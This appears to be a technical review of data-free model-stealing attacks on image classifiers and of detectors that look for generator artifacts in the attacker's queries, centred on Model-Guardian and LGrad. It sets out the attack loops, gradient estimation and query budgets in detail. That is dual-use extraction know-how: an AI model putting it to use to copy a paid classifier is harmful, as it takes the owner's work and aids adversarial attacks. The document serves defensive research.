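# Detecting data-free model stealing from traces in the queries

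## How a classifier is copied without real data

In model stealing, also called model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without seeing its parameters or training data. The attacker collects many answers and trains a second model to give the same ones. In data-free model stealing, the attacker does this without any real examples from the model's field. A neural network called a generator makes every input by turning random numbers into pictures. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

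Every query in such an attack comes from a generator, so a defender might recognise the attack by an artifact, a regular trace that generating an image leaves in it. In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a detector on this idea and reported that it catches seven different attacks, although its training images came from only one of the seven and from two general-purpose image generators. How much this result matters depends partly on what the seven attacks do and what kind of images they send.

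### The service and its attacker

Companies sell access to classifiers over the internet. A customer uploads a picture, pays for the query and gets an answer back. The classifier being sold is the victim model, and the copy that an attacker trains on its answers is the clone model. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, distinguish two motives for making a clone. The first is theft, which gives the attacker a competing product without the owner's expense of collecting and labelling data. The second is reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the clone to work out adversarial examples. These are pictures with small deliberate changes that make a classifier err, and they often fool the victim too. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, crafted such pictures on a clone with a standard method and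 fooled the victim 91.04% of the time. Pictures crafted on an independent model, trained on the same real data as the victim, fooled it only 55.01% of the time. They attribute the difference to the millions of queries used to train the clone, which had brought its gradients close to the victim's.

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) sorts stealing attacks by what the attacker starts with: a small part of the victim's training data, a surrogate set of other real pictures, or nothing. *DeepTracer* (2025) uses the same division under slightly different names. Surrogate pictures work well only if they resemble the victim's training data. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) attacked a victim that scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The clone reached 93.5% when the queries were photographs from the closely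 related CIFAR-100 set. It reached 66.6% at best with pictures of house numbers (the SVHN set), and 37.2% with handwritten digits. An attacker copying, say, a classifier of rare medical images may have no surrogate pictures that are close enough.

Pure random noise is a poor substitute for real data. Kariyappa and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 and got a clone with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. On house numbers, a much easier task, noise alone gave 77.68%. So for anything harder than digits, the attacker needs images that get informative outputs from the victim, and data-free attacks train a generator to produce them.

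A classifier can answer a query with a soft label, which gives a probability for every class, or a hard label, which gives only the top class. A slight change to a picture slightly changes the probabilities in a soft label, and several attacks rely on this. A hard label usually stays the same until the picture crosses a boundary between classes. The literature disagrees about which form is normal in practice. Truong and colleagues write that most commercial interfaces return probabilities, while Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, write that most return only the top label. Yang and colleagues tested with soft labels, which make the attack easier.

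The attacker also has a query budget, a limit on the number of queries set by cost or caution. Yang and colleagues allowed 10 million queries for CIFAR-100 and 20 million each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. The CIFAR-10 training set holds 50,000 pictures, so a budget of 20 million allows 400 queries for each training picture.

The defender sees the content of each picture, the order and pace of the queries, and the account that sent them, but not the generator or the clone, which stay on the attacker's machine. The defender also cannot easily tell when two accounts belong to one person, and Nguyen and colleagues think that attackers can get around query limits by opening more accounts.

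### The loop

$V$ is the victim, $C$ is the clone and $G$ is the generator. The clone and generator have adjustable parameters $\theta_C$ and $\theta_G$. The attack repeats four steps until the budget runs out.

1. The attacker draws a vector of random numbers $z$ and feeds it to the generator, which outputs a picture $x = G(z)$.
2. The attacker sends $x$ to the victim and records the answer $V(x)$.
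3. The attacker adjusts the clone so that its own answer $C(x)$ moves closer to $V(x)$.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator so that its next pictures make $C$ and $V$ disagree more.

With $\ell$ for some measure of the disagreement between two answers, the clone's objective is

$$\min_{\theta_C}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell\big(V(G(z)),\,C(G(z))\big)\big]$$

and the generator's objective is the same quantity with the sign reversed:

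$$\max_{\theta_G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell\big(V(G(z)),\,C(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained against a discriminator, a second network that is trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. Truong and colleagues point out that a GAN's generator has a fixed target, which is the look of a collection of real pictures. Here the target changes as the clone learns, because the useful pictures are always the ones that the current clone still gets wrong. Neither formula rewards a picture for looking like a recognizable object or scene.

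The choice of $\ell$ has a large effect on the clone's accuracy. MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i V_i \log (V_i/C_i)$, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Truong and colleagues argue that its gradient shrinks as the clone approaches the victim, so the generator stops improving when it is most needed. Their attack, DFME, instead sums the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. The service does not return logits, but the attacker can closely approximate them by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the mean of the logarithms. On CIFAR-10, this change raised the clone's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%.

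Step 4 has a difficulty that step 3 lacks. To adjust the clone, the attacker needs only the victim's answers. To adjust the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement would change if the picture changed, and that depends on the inside of the victim. By the chain rule the required gradient splits in two:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}.$$

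The second factor involves only the attacker's own generator, so ordinary backpropagation supplies it. MAZE and DFME estimate the first factor by experiment. The attacker nudges the picture a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u_i$, queries the victim again, and notes how much the disagreement has changed. With $m$ directions and $n$ pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture), the estimate is

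$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n\,\big(\ell(x+\epsilon u_i)-\ell(x)\big)}{\epsilon}\,u_i .$$

Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries. Kariyappa and colleagues used ten directions, one generator step and five clone steps per round, and batches of 128 pictures. Each round therefore took $128 \times (11 + 5) = 2{,}048$ queries, more than two thirds of which went to the generator. DFME uses a single direction. One random direction in 3,072 dimensions gives a very poor estimate of a gradient, but the estimate has the right sign, and that seems to be enough. When Truong and colleagues flipped the sign at random half the time, the clone never exceeded 20% accuracy.

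This method leaves groups of nearly identical pictures in the query traffic. They make up eleven of every sixteen queries in MAZE and two of every seven in DFME. MAZE's step of 0.001, spread over a picture's 3,072 values, changes a typical pixel by roughly 0.00002 on a scale from −1 to 1, about 1/400 of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. A service that accepted only such files would round most pixels back to the same value.

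### Seven attacks

Yang and colleagues tested their defence against seven attacks, which differ mainly in how the generator gets its training signal. DaST, the oldest (2020), uses a generator with several branches and a loss tied to class labels. Beetham and colleagues note that DaST was designed mainly to produce a model for crafting adversarial examples, which may be why its clones classify so badly. MAZE and DFME estimate the victim's gradient as described above. MAZE also retrains the clone on old queries to keep it from forgetting them.

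The remaining four attacks avoid the estimate. DFMS, by Sanyal and colleagues, uses the clone's gradients in place of the victim's, since the clone should grow more like the victim as the attack goes on. It starts from a GAN trained on pictures that may be unrelated to the victim's task, or even on drawings of overlapping shapes against a plain background. A discriminator then keeps the generator's output close to those pictures, and another loss spreads the output evenly over the classes. DFMS works with hard labels because it needs no probabilities. Sanyal and colleagues limited it to about 8 million queries, compared with 4 billion for an earlier hard-label method.

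Dual Student trains two clones, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and sets the generator to find pictures on which the two disagree. The justification is the triangle inequality:

$$\|C_1(x)-C_2(x)\| \le \|C_1(x)-V(x)\| + \|C_2(x)-V(x)\|.$$

If the two clones differ on a picture, at least one of them differs from the victim, so the picture is worth querying. The attacker owns both clones and can compute their gradients exactly, which Beetham and colleagues say saves two of the seven queries that DFME uses. DisGUIDE, published in the same year, also uses disagreement between clones and adds a term that rewards a balanced spread of classes. The extra term probably explains much of its lead on datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues list 69.47% for DisGUIDE and 46.52% for Dual Student, and Beetham and colleagues attribute their weaker results there to the lack of such a term. QUDA freezes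 a GAN already trained on unrelated public pictures and uses it as a rough guide to what pictures look like.

The table lists the CIFAR-10 accuracy that Yang and colleagues report for undefended clones of a victim that scores 95.54%, alongside figures from other papers for the same attacks.

| Attack | Clone accuracy in Yang and colleagues | The same attack elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DaST | 35.18% | – |
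| MAZE | 45.60% | 89.85% at 30 million queries (Kariyappa and colleagues); 45.6% at 20 million (Truong and colleagues, re-run) |
| DFME | 88.10% | 88.1% at 20 million (Truong and colleagues); 59.09% at 30 million (Nguyen and colleagues, re-run) |
| DFMS | 91.24% | 88.51% (Beetham and colleagues, re-run) |
| DisGUIDE | 94.02% | 81.82% at 10 million, hard labels (Nguyen and colleagues, re-run) |
| Dual Student | 91.36% | 91.34% at 20 million (Beetham and colleagues) |
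| QUDA | 86.94% | – |

Yang and colleagues list 45.6% for MAZE, far below the result its inventors reported, a clone nearly as good as their victim, which scored 92.26%. The 45.6% is exactly the best that Truong and colleagues achieved when they tried to reproduce MAZE from the published description, after the inventors had declined to share their code. Yang and colleagues' 88.10% for DFME also matches the published figure, and their 91.24% for DFMS matches the soft-label result that Beetham and colleagues quote from the original paper. On CIFAR-100 they give DFME 26.46%, the number that Beetham and colleagues had printed for a different victim. Yang and colleagues say that they averaged five runs of each experiment, but new averages would be unlikely to match earlier figures so often, so at least part of the undefended row seems to come from the literature. That would be a common enough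 shortcut, but it would mean that the clones with and without the defence may not come from the same code or the same victim.

The ImageNet result is also odd, because the DisGUIDE clone comes closer to the victim's accuracy there (61.64% against 62.08%) than on either of the two smaller datasets.

Re-runs by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some of these numbers are fragile. They noticed that DisGUIDE had rescaled the victim's training data to between −1 and 1, the same range as the attacker's generator. A real attacker would rarely know the victim's input range. Without the rescaling, and with half the queries and only hard labels, DisGUIDE scored about twelve points below the figure in Yang and colleagues. DFME dropped by almost thirty points, even though it kept its soft labels and had 30 million queries. Nguyen and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the rescaling, so it is only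 a likely cause of the lower scores.

### What the queries look like, and newer attacks

DFME's generator is small. It has three convolutional layers, with up-sampling layers between them that enlarge a coarse grid of values into a finer one. Its pictures do not look much like photographs and do not need to. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing in Hard Label Setting*, concede that their own method and the existing ones produce samples that "lack any semantic information", meaning that a person would not see any recognisable object in them. DFMS and QUDA keep the generator's output closer to real or drawn pictures, so their queries should look somewhat less strange.

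These queries are usually called out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the data the owner trained the victim on. A detector that flags such a picture may be responding to the fine trace of the generator, or only to the fact that the picture does not depict anything. A high detection rate on these attacks is therefore not enough to show that the detector recognizes the generator's artifacts.

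QEDG, an attack by Pei and colleagues, is designed to use fewer queries. Its generator produces pictures that the clone cannot clearly assign to one class, and spreads them along the clone's decision boundaries. When the victim and clone give a picture the same label, the attacker also flips and rotates it and reuses the victim's answer for the new versions, which requires no further queries. With 30,000 hard-label queries, QEDG produced a CIFAR-10 clone with 43.86% accuracy, while DFME and DaST reached about 12% with 250,000.

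Nguyen and colleagues deal with another weakness, which is that the clone's accuracy swings up and down during the attack. In one DisGUIDE run on CIFAR-10 an attacker who stopped at 7.4 million queries would have had a clone of 51.43%, and one who stopped at 8.8 million a clone of 74.10%. The attacker has no real test pictures and cannot tell which clone is the good one. The cause, they suggest, is that every update of the generator changes the kind of picture the clone trains on. In their attack, MetaDFME, the attacker keeps a base generator and adapts a copy of it to the current clones for two steps. The copy makes the queries, and the base then moves a small way towards it:

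$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \eta\,(\hat\theta_G - \theta_G),$$

where $\hat\theta_G$ are the adapted parameters and $\eta$ is a step size. The base thus collects what successive generators have in common, and the pictures drift less. With 10 million hard-label queries MetaDFME reached 85.24% on CIFAR-10, and it had passed 75% after about 2 million. The generator is still a small network with two up-sampling layers, so if that design leaves a trace, MetaDFME's queries ought to carry it as well.

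That may not hold for the attacks of 2026. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) replaces the untrained generator with a pre-trained diffusion model, the kind of system behind current text-to-image tools. Data-free stealing has also spread beyond images (*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). *FlowGuard* (2026), for example, concerns attacks on intrusion detectors for energy networks, where image artifacts can't help a defender.

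### Two families of defence

Defences used during an attack fall into two families. Detection methods try to recognise malicious queries so that the owner can refuse them, close the account or send back worthless answers. Output perturbation alters the returned probabilities or labels to make them worse training data. Yang and colleagues call these passive and active defences, and their own system combines the two. Watermarks do not prevent copying, but they help an owner prove afterwards that a model is a copy.

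Detectors and output perturbation are measured differently. A detector's detection rate is the share of malicious queries that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign queries that it flags by mistake. Several papers call the detection rate "detection accuracy", and some compute both rates over batches of queries instead of single pictures, which can change the numbers greatly. Output perturbation is usually measured by clone accuracy, which is the clone's accuracy on the victim's test set, and benign accuracy, which is the accuracy that honest users get from the defended service. Yang and colleagues define the defender's aim as making clone accuracy as low as possible while keeping benign accuracy above some threshold. A detection rate does not translate directly into a clone accuracy, because an attacker who has 90% of their queries flagged still receives intact answers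 to the other 10%, and what the clone can learn from those answers depends on how many the attacker collects before the owner closes the account.

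## What image forensics has found about traces in generated pictures

The idea that generators leave artifacts comes from image forensics, which tries to tell genuine pictures from fakes. Its researchers mostly worry about fake photographs that deceive people, not stolen classifiers. In 2019 and 2020, several groups traced many of the artifacts to one step that nearly all image generators used at the time.

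### Why enlarging a picture leaves a pattern

A generator usually builds its picture by up-sampling a small grid of values, often several times in a row. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) showed that the two most common kinds of up-sampling layer both insert a zero after every value, then run a small filter over the result to fill the gaps. Nearest-neighbour interpolation uses a fixed filter that copies each value into the gap beside it, while transposed convolution uses a filter that the network learns during training.

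A row of four brightness values, 4, 6, 4, 2, is enough to show the problem. Inserting zeros gives 4, 0, 6, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a row as a sum of waves, and its output $X(k)$ gives the strength of the wave that rises and falls $k$ times across the row. For the original row the strengths are 16, 4, 0, 4. The 16 is the constant part (the overall brightness), the 4 is one slow wave, and the last value only mirrors the second. For the row with zeros, $X'(k)=X(k)$ when $k$ is below 4, because the zeros add nothing to the sum. Above that,

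$$X'(k+4)=\sum_{n=0}^{3}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i (k+4)(2n)/8}=\sum_{n=0}^{3}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/4}\,e^{-2\pi i n}=X(k),$$

since $e^{-2\pi i n}$ equals 1 for every whole number $n$. The new spectrum is therefore 16, 4, 0, 4, 16, 4, 0, 4, which is the old one written out twice. The overall brightness has turned up again at $k=4$, the fastest alternation that eight pixels can hold: light, dark, light, dark.

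The filter is supposed to remove the copy. The table gives the strengths after each of three filters, calculated as if the row's ends were joined. It leaves out $k=5$ to $7$, which mirror $k=3$ to $1$.

| Row of eight | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros inserted: 4, 0, 6, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Each value copied: 4, 4, 6, 6, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 32 | 7.39 | 0 | 3.06 | 0 |
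| Gaps filled with the average of the neighbours: 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3 | 32 | 6.83 | 0 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Each value copied at 90% strength: 4, 3.6, 6, 5.4, 4, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 30.4 | 7.02 | 0 | 2.93 | 1.6 |

A perfect enlargement would contain only the brightness and the slow wave. Copying leaves a fast wave at $k=3$ with about 40% of the slow wave's strength, and averaging leaves about 17%. The last row imitates a slightly unbalanced learned filter, which leaves a faint stripe at $k=4$ because training does not guarantee that a learned filter will cancel the copy. In a two-dimensional picture the stripes become a checkerboard. Zhang and colleagues found this checkerboard in a face made by a generator with two successive up-sampling layers. It appeared in the spectrum as bright spots at one quarter and three quarters of the width and height.

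Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, used similar mathematics and showed that smoothing can also go too far. They shrank real photographs by half and trained a small network to restore them. Transposed convolution gave the restored pictures too much fine detail, in the form of high-frequency noise, while interpolation gave them too little and left them blurred. Even when the training penalised errors in the spectrum, a single learned filter of 3 × 3 pixels could not correct them, but three layers of 5 × 5 filters greatly reduced them. So the artifact comes from common design choices, and an attacker could train a generator to leave less of it.

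### The studies of 2019 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues trained one detector on pixels and another on frequency spectra. The fakes came from CycleGAN, a GAN that turns pictures of one thing into pictures of another, such as zebras into horses. They trained both detectors only on horse pictures, then tested them on fourteen categories, from oranges to satellite images. The pixel detector averaged 81.2% accuracy and the spectrum detector 92.9%. On StarGAN, a generator with a similar structure, the spectrum detector scored 100% and the pixel detector 65.1%. On GauGAN, which has five nearest-neighbour up-sampling layers where CycleGAN has two transposed convolutions, the spectrum detector scored 50.3%, no better than guessing. The type of up-sampling layer seems to explain at least part of this failure. When the group swapped the up-sampling layers in CycleGAN, a detector trained on transposed-convolution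 fakes scored 54.0% on nearest-neighbour fakes. Training on both kinds raised that to 96.5%.

In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) averaged the spectra of 10,000 pictures from each of several GANs. In natural photographs, the power at a frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. The GAN spectra also fell, but often had a grid-like pattern as well. The group then trained a simple linear classifier to separate real faces from StyleGAN faces. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, its accuracy was 75.78% using pixels and 100% using frequencies.

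They also trained three versions of StyleGAN on bedroom pictures, each with a different up-sampling filter. The linear frequency classifier scored 98.24% with plain copying, 85.96% with the standard smoothing and 84.20% with heavier smoothing. This is probably the best evidence that up-sampling causes the traces, because the rest of the generator stayed the same. Smoothing did not remove the traces completely, and a small neural network still separated all three versions from real pictures perfectly.

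Durall and colleagues reduced each picture to a single curve, the average power at each frequency, and fed the curve to a standard classifier. On Faces-HQ, their own collection of large portraits, they reported 100% accuracy, even with 20 labelled pictures. Their stated split of 80% for training and 20% for testing would leave only four of those 20 pictures to test on, so the 100% accuracy they also reported with 1,000 and 4,000 pictures is more convincing. On frames from manipulated videos in the FaceForensics++ collection, accuracy was 85%.

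*CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Wang and colleagues, 2019) is the study closest to the problem of catching unknown stealing attacks, because it tested a detector on generators it had not been trained on. According to *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images* (Mahara and Rishe, 2025), the group trained a standard image network on 720,000 pictures, half of them real and half from a single generator, ProGAN. They blurred or JPEG-compressed some of the training pictures so that the detector would not depend on fragile details. The detector also recognised pictures from other generators, including StyleGAN, BigGAN, CycleGAN, StarGAN and GauGAN. Wang and colleagues concluded that these generators share detectable fingerprints, but warned that this might not last. They also pointed out that a forger who needs only one fake can make many and keep one that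 passes. Someone stealing a classifier needs answers to thousands or millions of queries, so finding one picture that passes helps them much less.

*Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring, 2020) tested detectors across generators, data sets and kinds of post-processing and judged them not yet robust enough for real use. *Self-supervised GAN Detector* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2021) later retrained three of the methods above on ProGAN pictures from twenty categories and tried them on seven other sources of fakes. Wang's method averaged 71.2%, Frank's 73.1% and Durall's 66.9%, though these figures come from the makers of a competing detector. On GauGAN, Wang's method had an accuracy of 79.3% but an average precision of 98.1%. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real pictures, regardless of the cut-off.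 The detector had therefore ranked the pictures almost correctly but put its cut-off in the wrong place. A service facing an unknown attack has the same difficulty, because it must set its cut-off before seeing any of the attacker's pictures.

### Newer generators

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the main source of synthetic pictures, and the early detectors do badly on them. *Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on GenImage, a collection of pictures from seven diffusion models and one GAN, always using a generator that the detector had not seen in training. Zhang's spectrum method averaged 57.2% and Wang's detector 59.6%. The paper's own method reached 77.1%, and 84.1% when given ten sample pictures from the new generator. *SlopeGuard* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Wang's detector at 97.6% on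 ProGAN but at 50.6% on BigGAN and 51.2% on GauGAN, two of the generators on which it was originally reported to work well.

Diffusion models seem to leave traces in their pictures, as GANs do, but different ones. Wu and colleagues write that the cues common to GANs disappear in diffusion models, which may be too strong. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on photographs that the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, had compressed and rebuilt. They trained another on photographs that a GAN had shrunk and enlarged again. The first detector did better on diffusion pictures, and the second did better on GAN pictures. Training on both kinds of fakes together did not reliably combine the strengths of the two detectors.

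Fu and colleagues looked at whether all generators might share a simpler trace in the slope at which a picture's spectrum falls off. They compared 1,000 real and 1,000 generated pictures for each of eight generators. The slopes of the fakes differed from those of the real pictures, but by different amounts for different generators, so no single threshold would work for all of them. They therefore use the slope only to supplement features from CLIP, a large network pre-trained on pictures and their captions. This combination averaged 97.5% on one collection of test sets and 85.1% on another, so detection overall works much better than the old methods suggest, although the hope of finding one low-level trace that identifies every generator's pictures has not held up well.

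Detectors may still transfer between some model-stealing attacks. A detector trained on queries from DFME's small generator may well recognise those from MetaDFME's similar one, just as Zhang's detector, trained on CycleGAN images, recognised StarGAN images. DiMEx uses a diffusion model, so it is more like the cases in which transfer failed.

### When the detector learns the wrong difference

A detector trained on real and fake pictures will use whatever distinguishes the two sets, and the sets often differ in ways unrelated to generation. Li and colleagues list subject, image size, compression format and collection method as examples. They cite one earlier study in which the fakes had characteristic dimensions, so size alone helped to predict the label. In another study they cite, differences in compression could largely determine scores on common benchmarks.

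The founding studies are open to the same doubt. In Faces-HQ, the real portraits come from two research collections and the fakes from two different sources, so the perfect score may partly reflect how each source processed its files. Durall and colleagues could not tell from the spectra whether the generators had used interpolation or someone had blurred the pictures afterwards. Their 100% score on the CelebA face collection is more reliable evidence, because they trained the generators on those photographs themselves.

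Zhang's compression test has a related weakness. The spectrum detector's score fell from 92.9% to 48.1% when the fakes were JPEG-compressed, and recovered to 89.3% after training on compressed fakes. But the group says it compressed only the fakes, so the retrained detector could have learned to recognise JPEG compression instead of up-sampling.

Newer work tries to make the two piles as alike as possible. In aligned training, every fake is a rebuilt version of a real photograph, with the same subject, size and file format. The method in *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses a milder remedy and saves the generated training pictures as JPEG files, like the real ones. It averaged 89.7% over ten benchmarks. NPR, a detector built around the links between neighbouring pixels that up-sampling creates, averaged 56.8% after training on the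 same pictures. That training set contained fakes from only one diffusion model, so the result does not show that up-sampling traces are useless, but it does count against relying on them alone. (LGrad, the forensic method that introduced gradients in place of pixels, belongs to the same search for low-level traces.)

The mismatch can be even larger in model stealing. The benign pictures are typically photographs from a standard data set, and the malicious queries may differ from them in subject, contrast, colour and noise all at once.

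### Two explanations for catching stealing queries

Forensic researchers study fakes that look real, so their detectors have to rely on subtle traces. Many stealing queries do not look real, so a detector could catch them by such traces or by their appearance.

According to the trace explanation, the detector responds to traces left by up-sampling. The generators in these attacks do up-sample, and most attackers do not train them for realism, so little in the training would remove the traces. The small size of the queries counts against this explanation. Frank and colleagues found weaker artifacts in images of 256 × 256 pixels than in images of 1024 × 1024, and attributed the difference to fewer up-sampling steps. The 32 × 32 queries in the CIFAR-10 attacks need even fewer steps.

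The appearance explanation is that the detector responds to a query because it does not look like a photograph. *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows that a similar approach can work even for realistic fakes. Its method measures how far a picture departs from real photographs in the features of an unmodified CLIP network. Chen and Zhang calibrated it on face forgeries and tested it on pictures from text-to-image systems. It scored a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real picture 82.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best competing method. However, its final step fits a linear classifier to labelled fakes, so it does not rely only on distance from photographs.

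The power of random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while a photograph's power falls steeply as frequency rises. A noise-like query therefore has more power at high frequencies than a photograph, even without up-sampling. Up-sampling also leaves copies of the image's spectrum at those frequencies, so excess power there is not enough to show that a query was up-sampled.

A deployed detector would behave differently under the two explanations. If it responds to up-sampling, it should transfer between attacks with similar generators, even when their queries look fairly natural, but miss an attack that builds its pictures without up-sampling. It might also flag honest customers who upload photographs enlarged with ordinary software. If it responds to appearance, the generator's design should hardly matter. DFMS would then be harder to catch, because it keeps its queries close to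 a set of training pictures, and honest customers who upload drawings, scans or very grainy photographs might be wrongly flagged.

An experiment could separate the effects of appearance and up-sampling by varying them independently. The experimenter would train a detector as usual on photographs and stealing queries, then count how many pictures it flags in each of four groups.

| Test pictures | If the detector responds to up-sampling | If it responds to appearance |
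|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | Passes | Passes |
| The same photographs, rebuilt by a network with up-sampling layers | Flags | Passes |
| Queries from an ordinary stealing generator | Flags | Flags |
| Queries from a stealing generator without up-sampling layers | Passes | Flags |

All four groups would need the same image size and file format. Jeong and colleagues have already built most of what the second group requires. They passed real photographs through three autoencoders, which had six up-sampling layers, one and none. The version with none would be a useful control, because any network may alter a picture slightly when it rebuilds it. As for the fourth group, Frank and colleagues thought it infeasible to build a large portrait generator without up-sampling, since every layer would have to work at full resolution. At 32 × 32 pixels, the amount of computation should be manageable.

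Jeong and colleagues trained their detector only on real horse photographs and rebuilt versions of them, so the real and fake pictures had the same subject. It averaged 78.0% on the seven other sources of fakes, ranging from 99.8% on StarGAN to 69.2% on face swaps. Traces from rebuilding a picture are therefore enough to catch some generators without relying on appearance. But the test fakes were realistic, so we can't infer which cue a detector would learn from noise-like queries, where both traces and appearance are available. Yang and colleagues' training set included pictures from general-purpose generators, which presumably look much more like photographs than the queries do. Appearance alone would have been a poor way to detect those pictures, although a detector can still learn one cue for realistic fakes and another for noise.

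## How the gradient-based detector works

Model-Guardian's detector converts each query image into a gradient representation, a map of how strongly each pixel affects the output of a fixed, pre-trained network. It then classifies this map rather than the image's pixels. Yang and colleagues took this idea almost unchanged from LGrad, a method for recognising fake photographs.

### LGrad

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning on Gradients*, wanted a detector that would still work on generators missing from its training set. They placed a second network, the transformation model, between the picture and the classifier. This network has learned some other task from other pictures, and its parameters never change. With $M$ for the transformation model and $x$ for the picture, the conversion is

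$$u = M(x), \qquad g = \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sum}(u)}{\partial x}.$$

The detector adds up the network's outputs $u$ and computes the gradient $g$ of the sum with respect to the input image. The gradient has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel. An entry of 3 means that raising that channel's value by a tiny amount $\delta$ raises the sum by about $3\delta$. Backpropagation, normally used to adjust a network's parameters, computes all the entries in one backward pass. The outputs have to be raw scores or features, because probabilities always add up to 1, which would make $g$ zero everywhere.

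Tan and colleagues scaled the gradients to between 0 and 255, the range of an ordinary image file. They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to separate the maps of real pictures from the maps of fakes. The training set held 18,000 horse images from ProGAN and 18,000 real ones. On test pictures from eight generators, LGrad averaged 86.3% accuracy. FrePGAN, the best earlier method in the comparison, averaged 74.9%, and Wang's pixel classifier, trained on the same horse images, averaged 52.5%. LGrad's accuracy varied by generator. It was 99.4% on ProGAN and 96.0% on StyleGAN, but 70.9% on GauGAN and 66.7% on face swaps.

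Accuracy also depended heavily on the transformation model. Tan and colleagues tried twelve networks, and the table shows the average accuracy over the eight generators for nine of them.

| Transformation model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN discriminator, trained on bedrooms | 86.3% |
| StyleGAN2 discriminator, trained on churches | 82.4% |
| ProGAN discriminator, trained on bedrooms | 80.9% |
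| StyleGAN discriminator, trained on cats | 79.9% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 77.1% |
| VGG16, an object classifier | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50, an object classifier | 73.4% |
| InceptionV3, an object classifier | 56.9% |
| ViT, an object classifier | 51.5% |

Discriminators are a natural choice because they score how real a picture looks. The gradient of that score shows how changing each pixel would make the picture look more or less real. But it is unclear why a StyleGAN discriminator trained on bedrooms should beat one trained on cats by more than six points. Tan and colleagues also chose the best discriminator by its accuracy on the same eight test sets, so the 86.3% is probably a little too high.

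The StyleGAN discriminator was trained on StyleGAN's fakes, so StyleGAN is not really an unseen generator for LGrad. This may have helped, but it can't explain the whole lead. Without StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, LGrad still averages 83.5% on the remaining six generators, against 73.6% for FrePGAN.

### What the gradient keeps and what it drops

Tan and colleagues write that the conversion filters out a picture's content and keeps only the pixels that matter to the transformation model. Yang and colleagues repeat the claim and use it to explain why their detector transfers between attacks. A network with two pixels and two features is enough to test it:

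$$u_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2), \qquad u_2=\max(0,\;2x_2-1).$$

Each feature is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose output is zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises linearly.

| Pixels $(x_1, x_2)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Gradient $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (30, 10) | 20 | 19 | (1, 1) |
| (0.2, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| (1.00, 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.98 | (1, 1) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 0 | 1 | (0, 2) |

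For (3, 1) both units respond, so the sum is $(x_1-x_2)+(2x_2-1)=x_1+x_2-1$, which has a slope of 1 in each pixel. The picture (30, 10) is at least ten times as bright and gives the same gradient. For (0.2, 1) the first unit is silent and only $2x_2-1$ remains, so the gradient is (0, 2). The gradient therefore records which units respond, not how bright the pixels are. (StyleGAN's discriminator uses a "leaky" unit, which keeps a slope of 0.2 when it would otherwise be silent. The third gradient would then be (0.2, 1.8), but the principle is the same.)

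The conversion removes some information, because any two pictures that switch on the same units get the same map, however much they differ in brightness or contrast. But which units switch on depends on what is in the picture. The unit $u_1$ switches on when the left pixel is brighter than the right one, so it responds to edges, which objects in photographs have. A discriminator trained on bedrooms presumably also has units that respond to windows and bed frames. Although the toy case shows that the map can lose brightness, it gives no reason to think that the map loses shapes.

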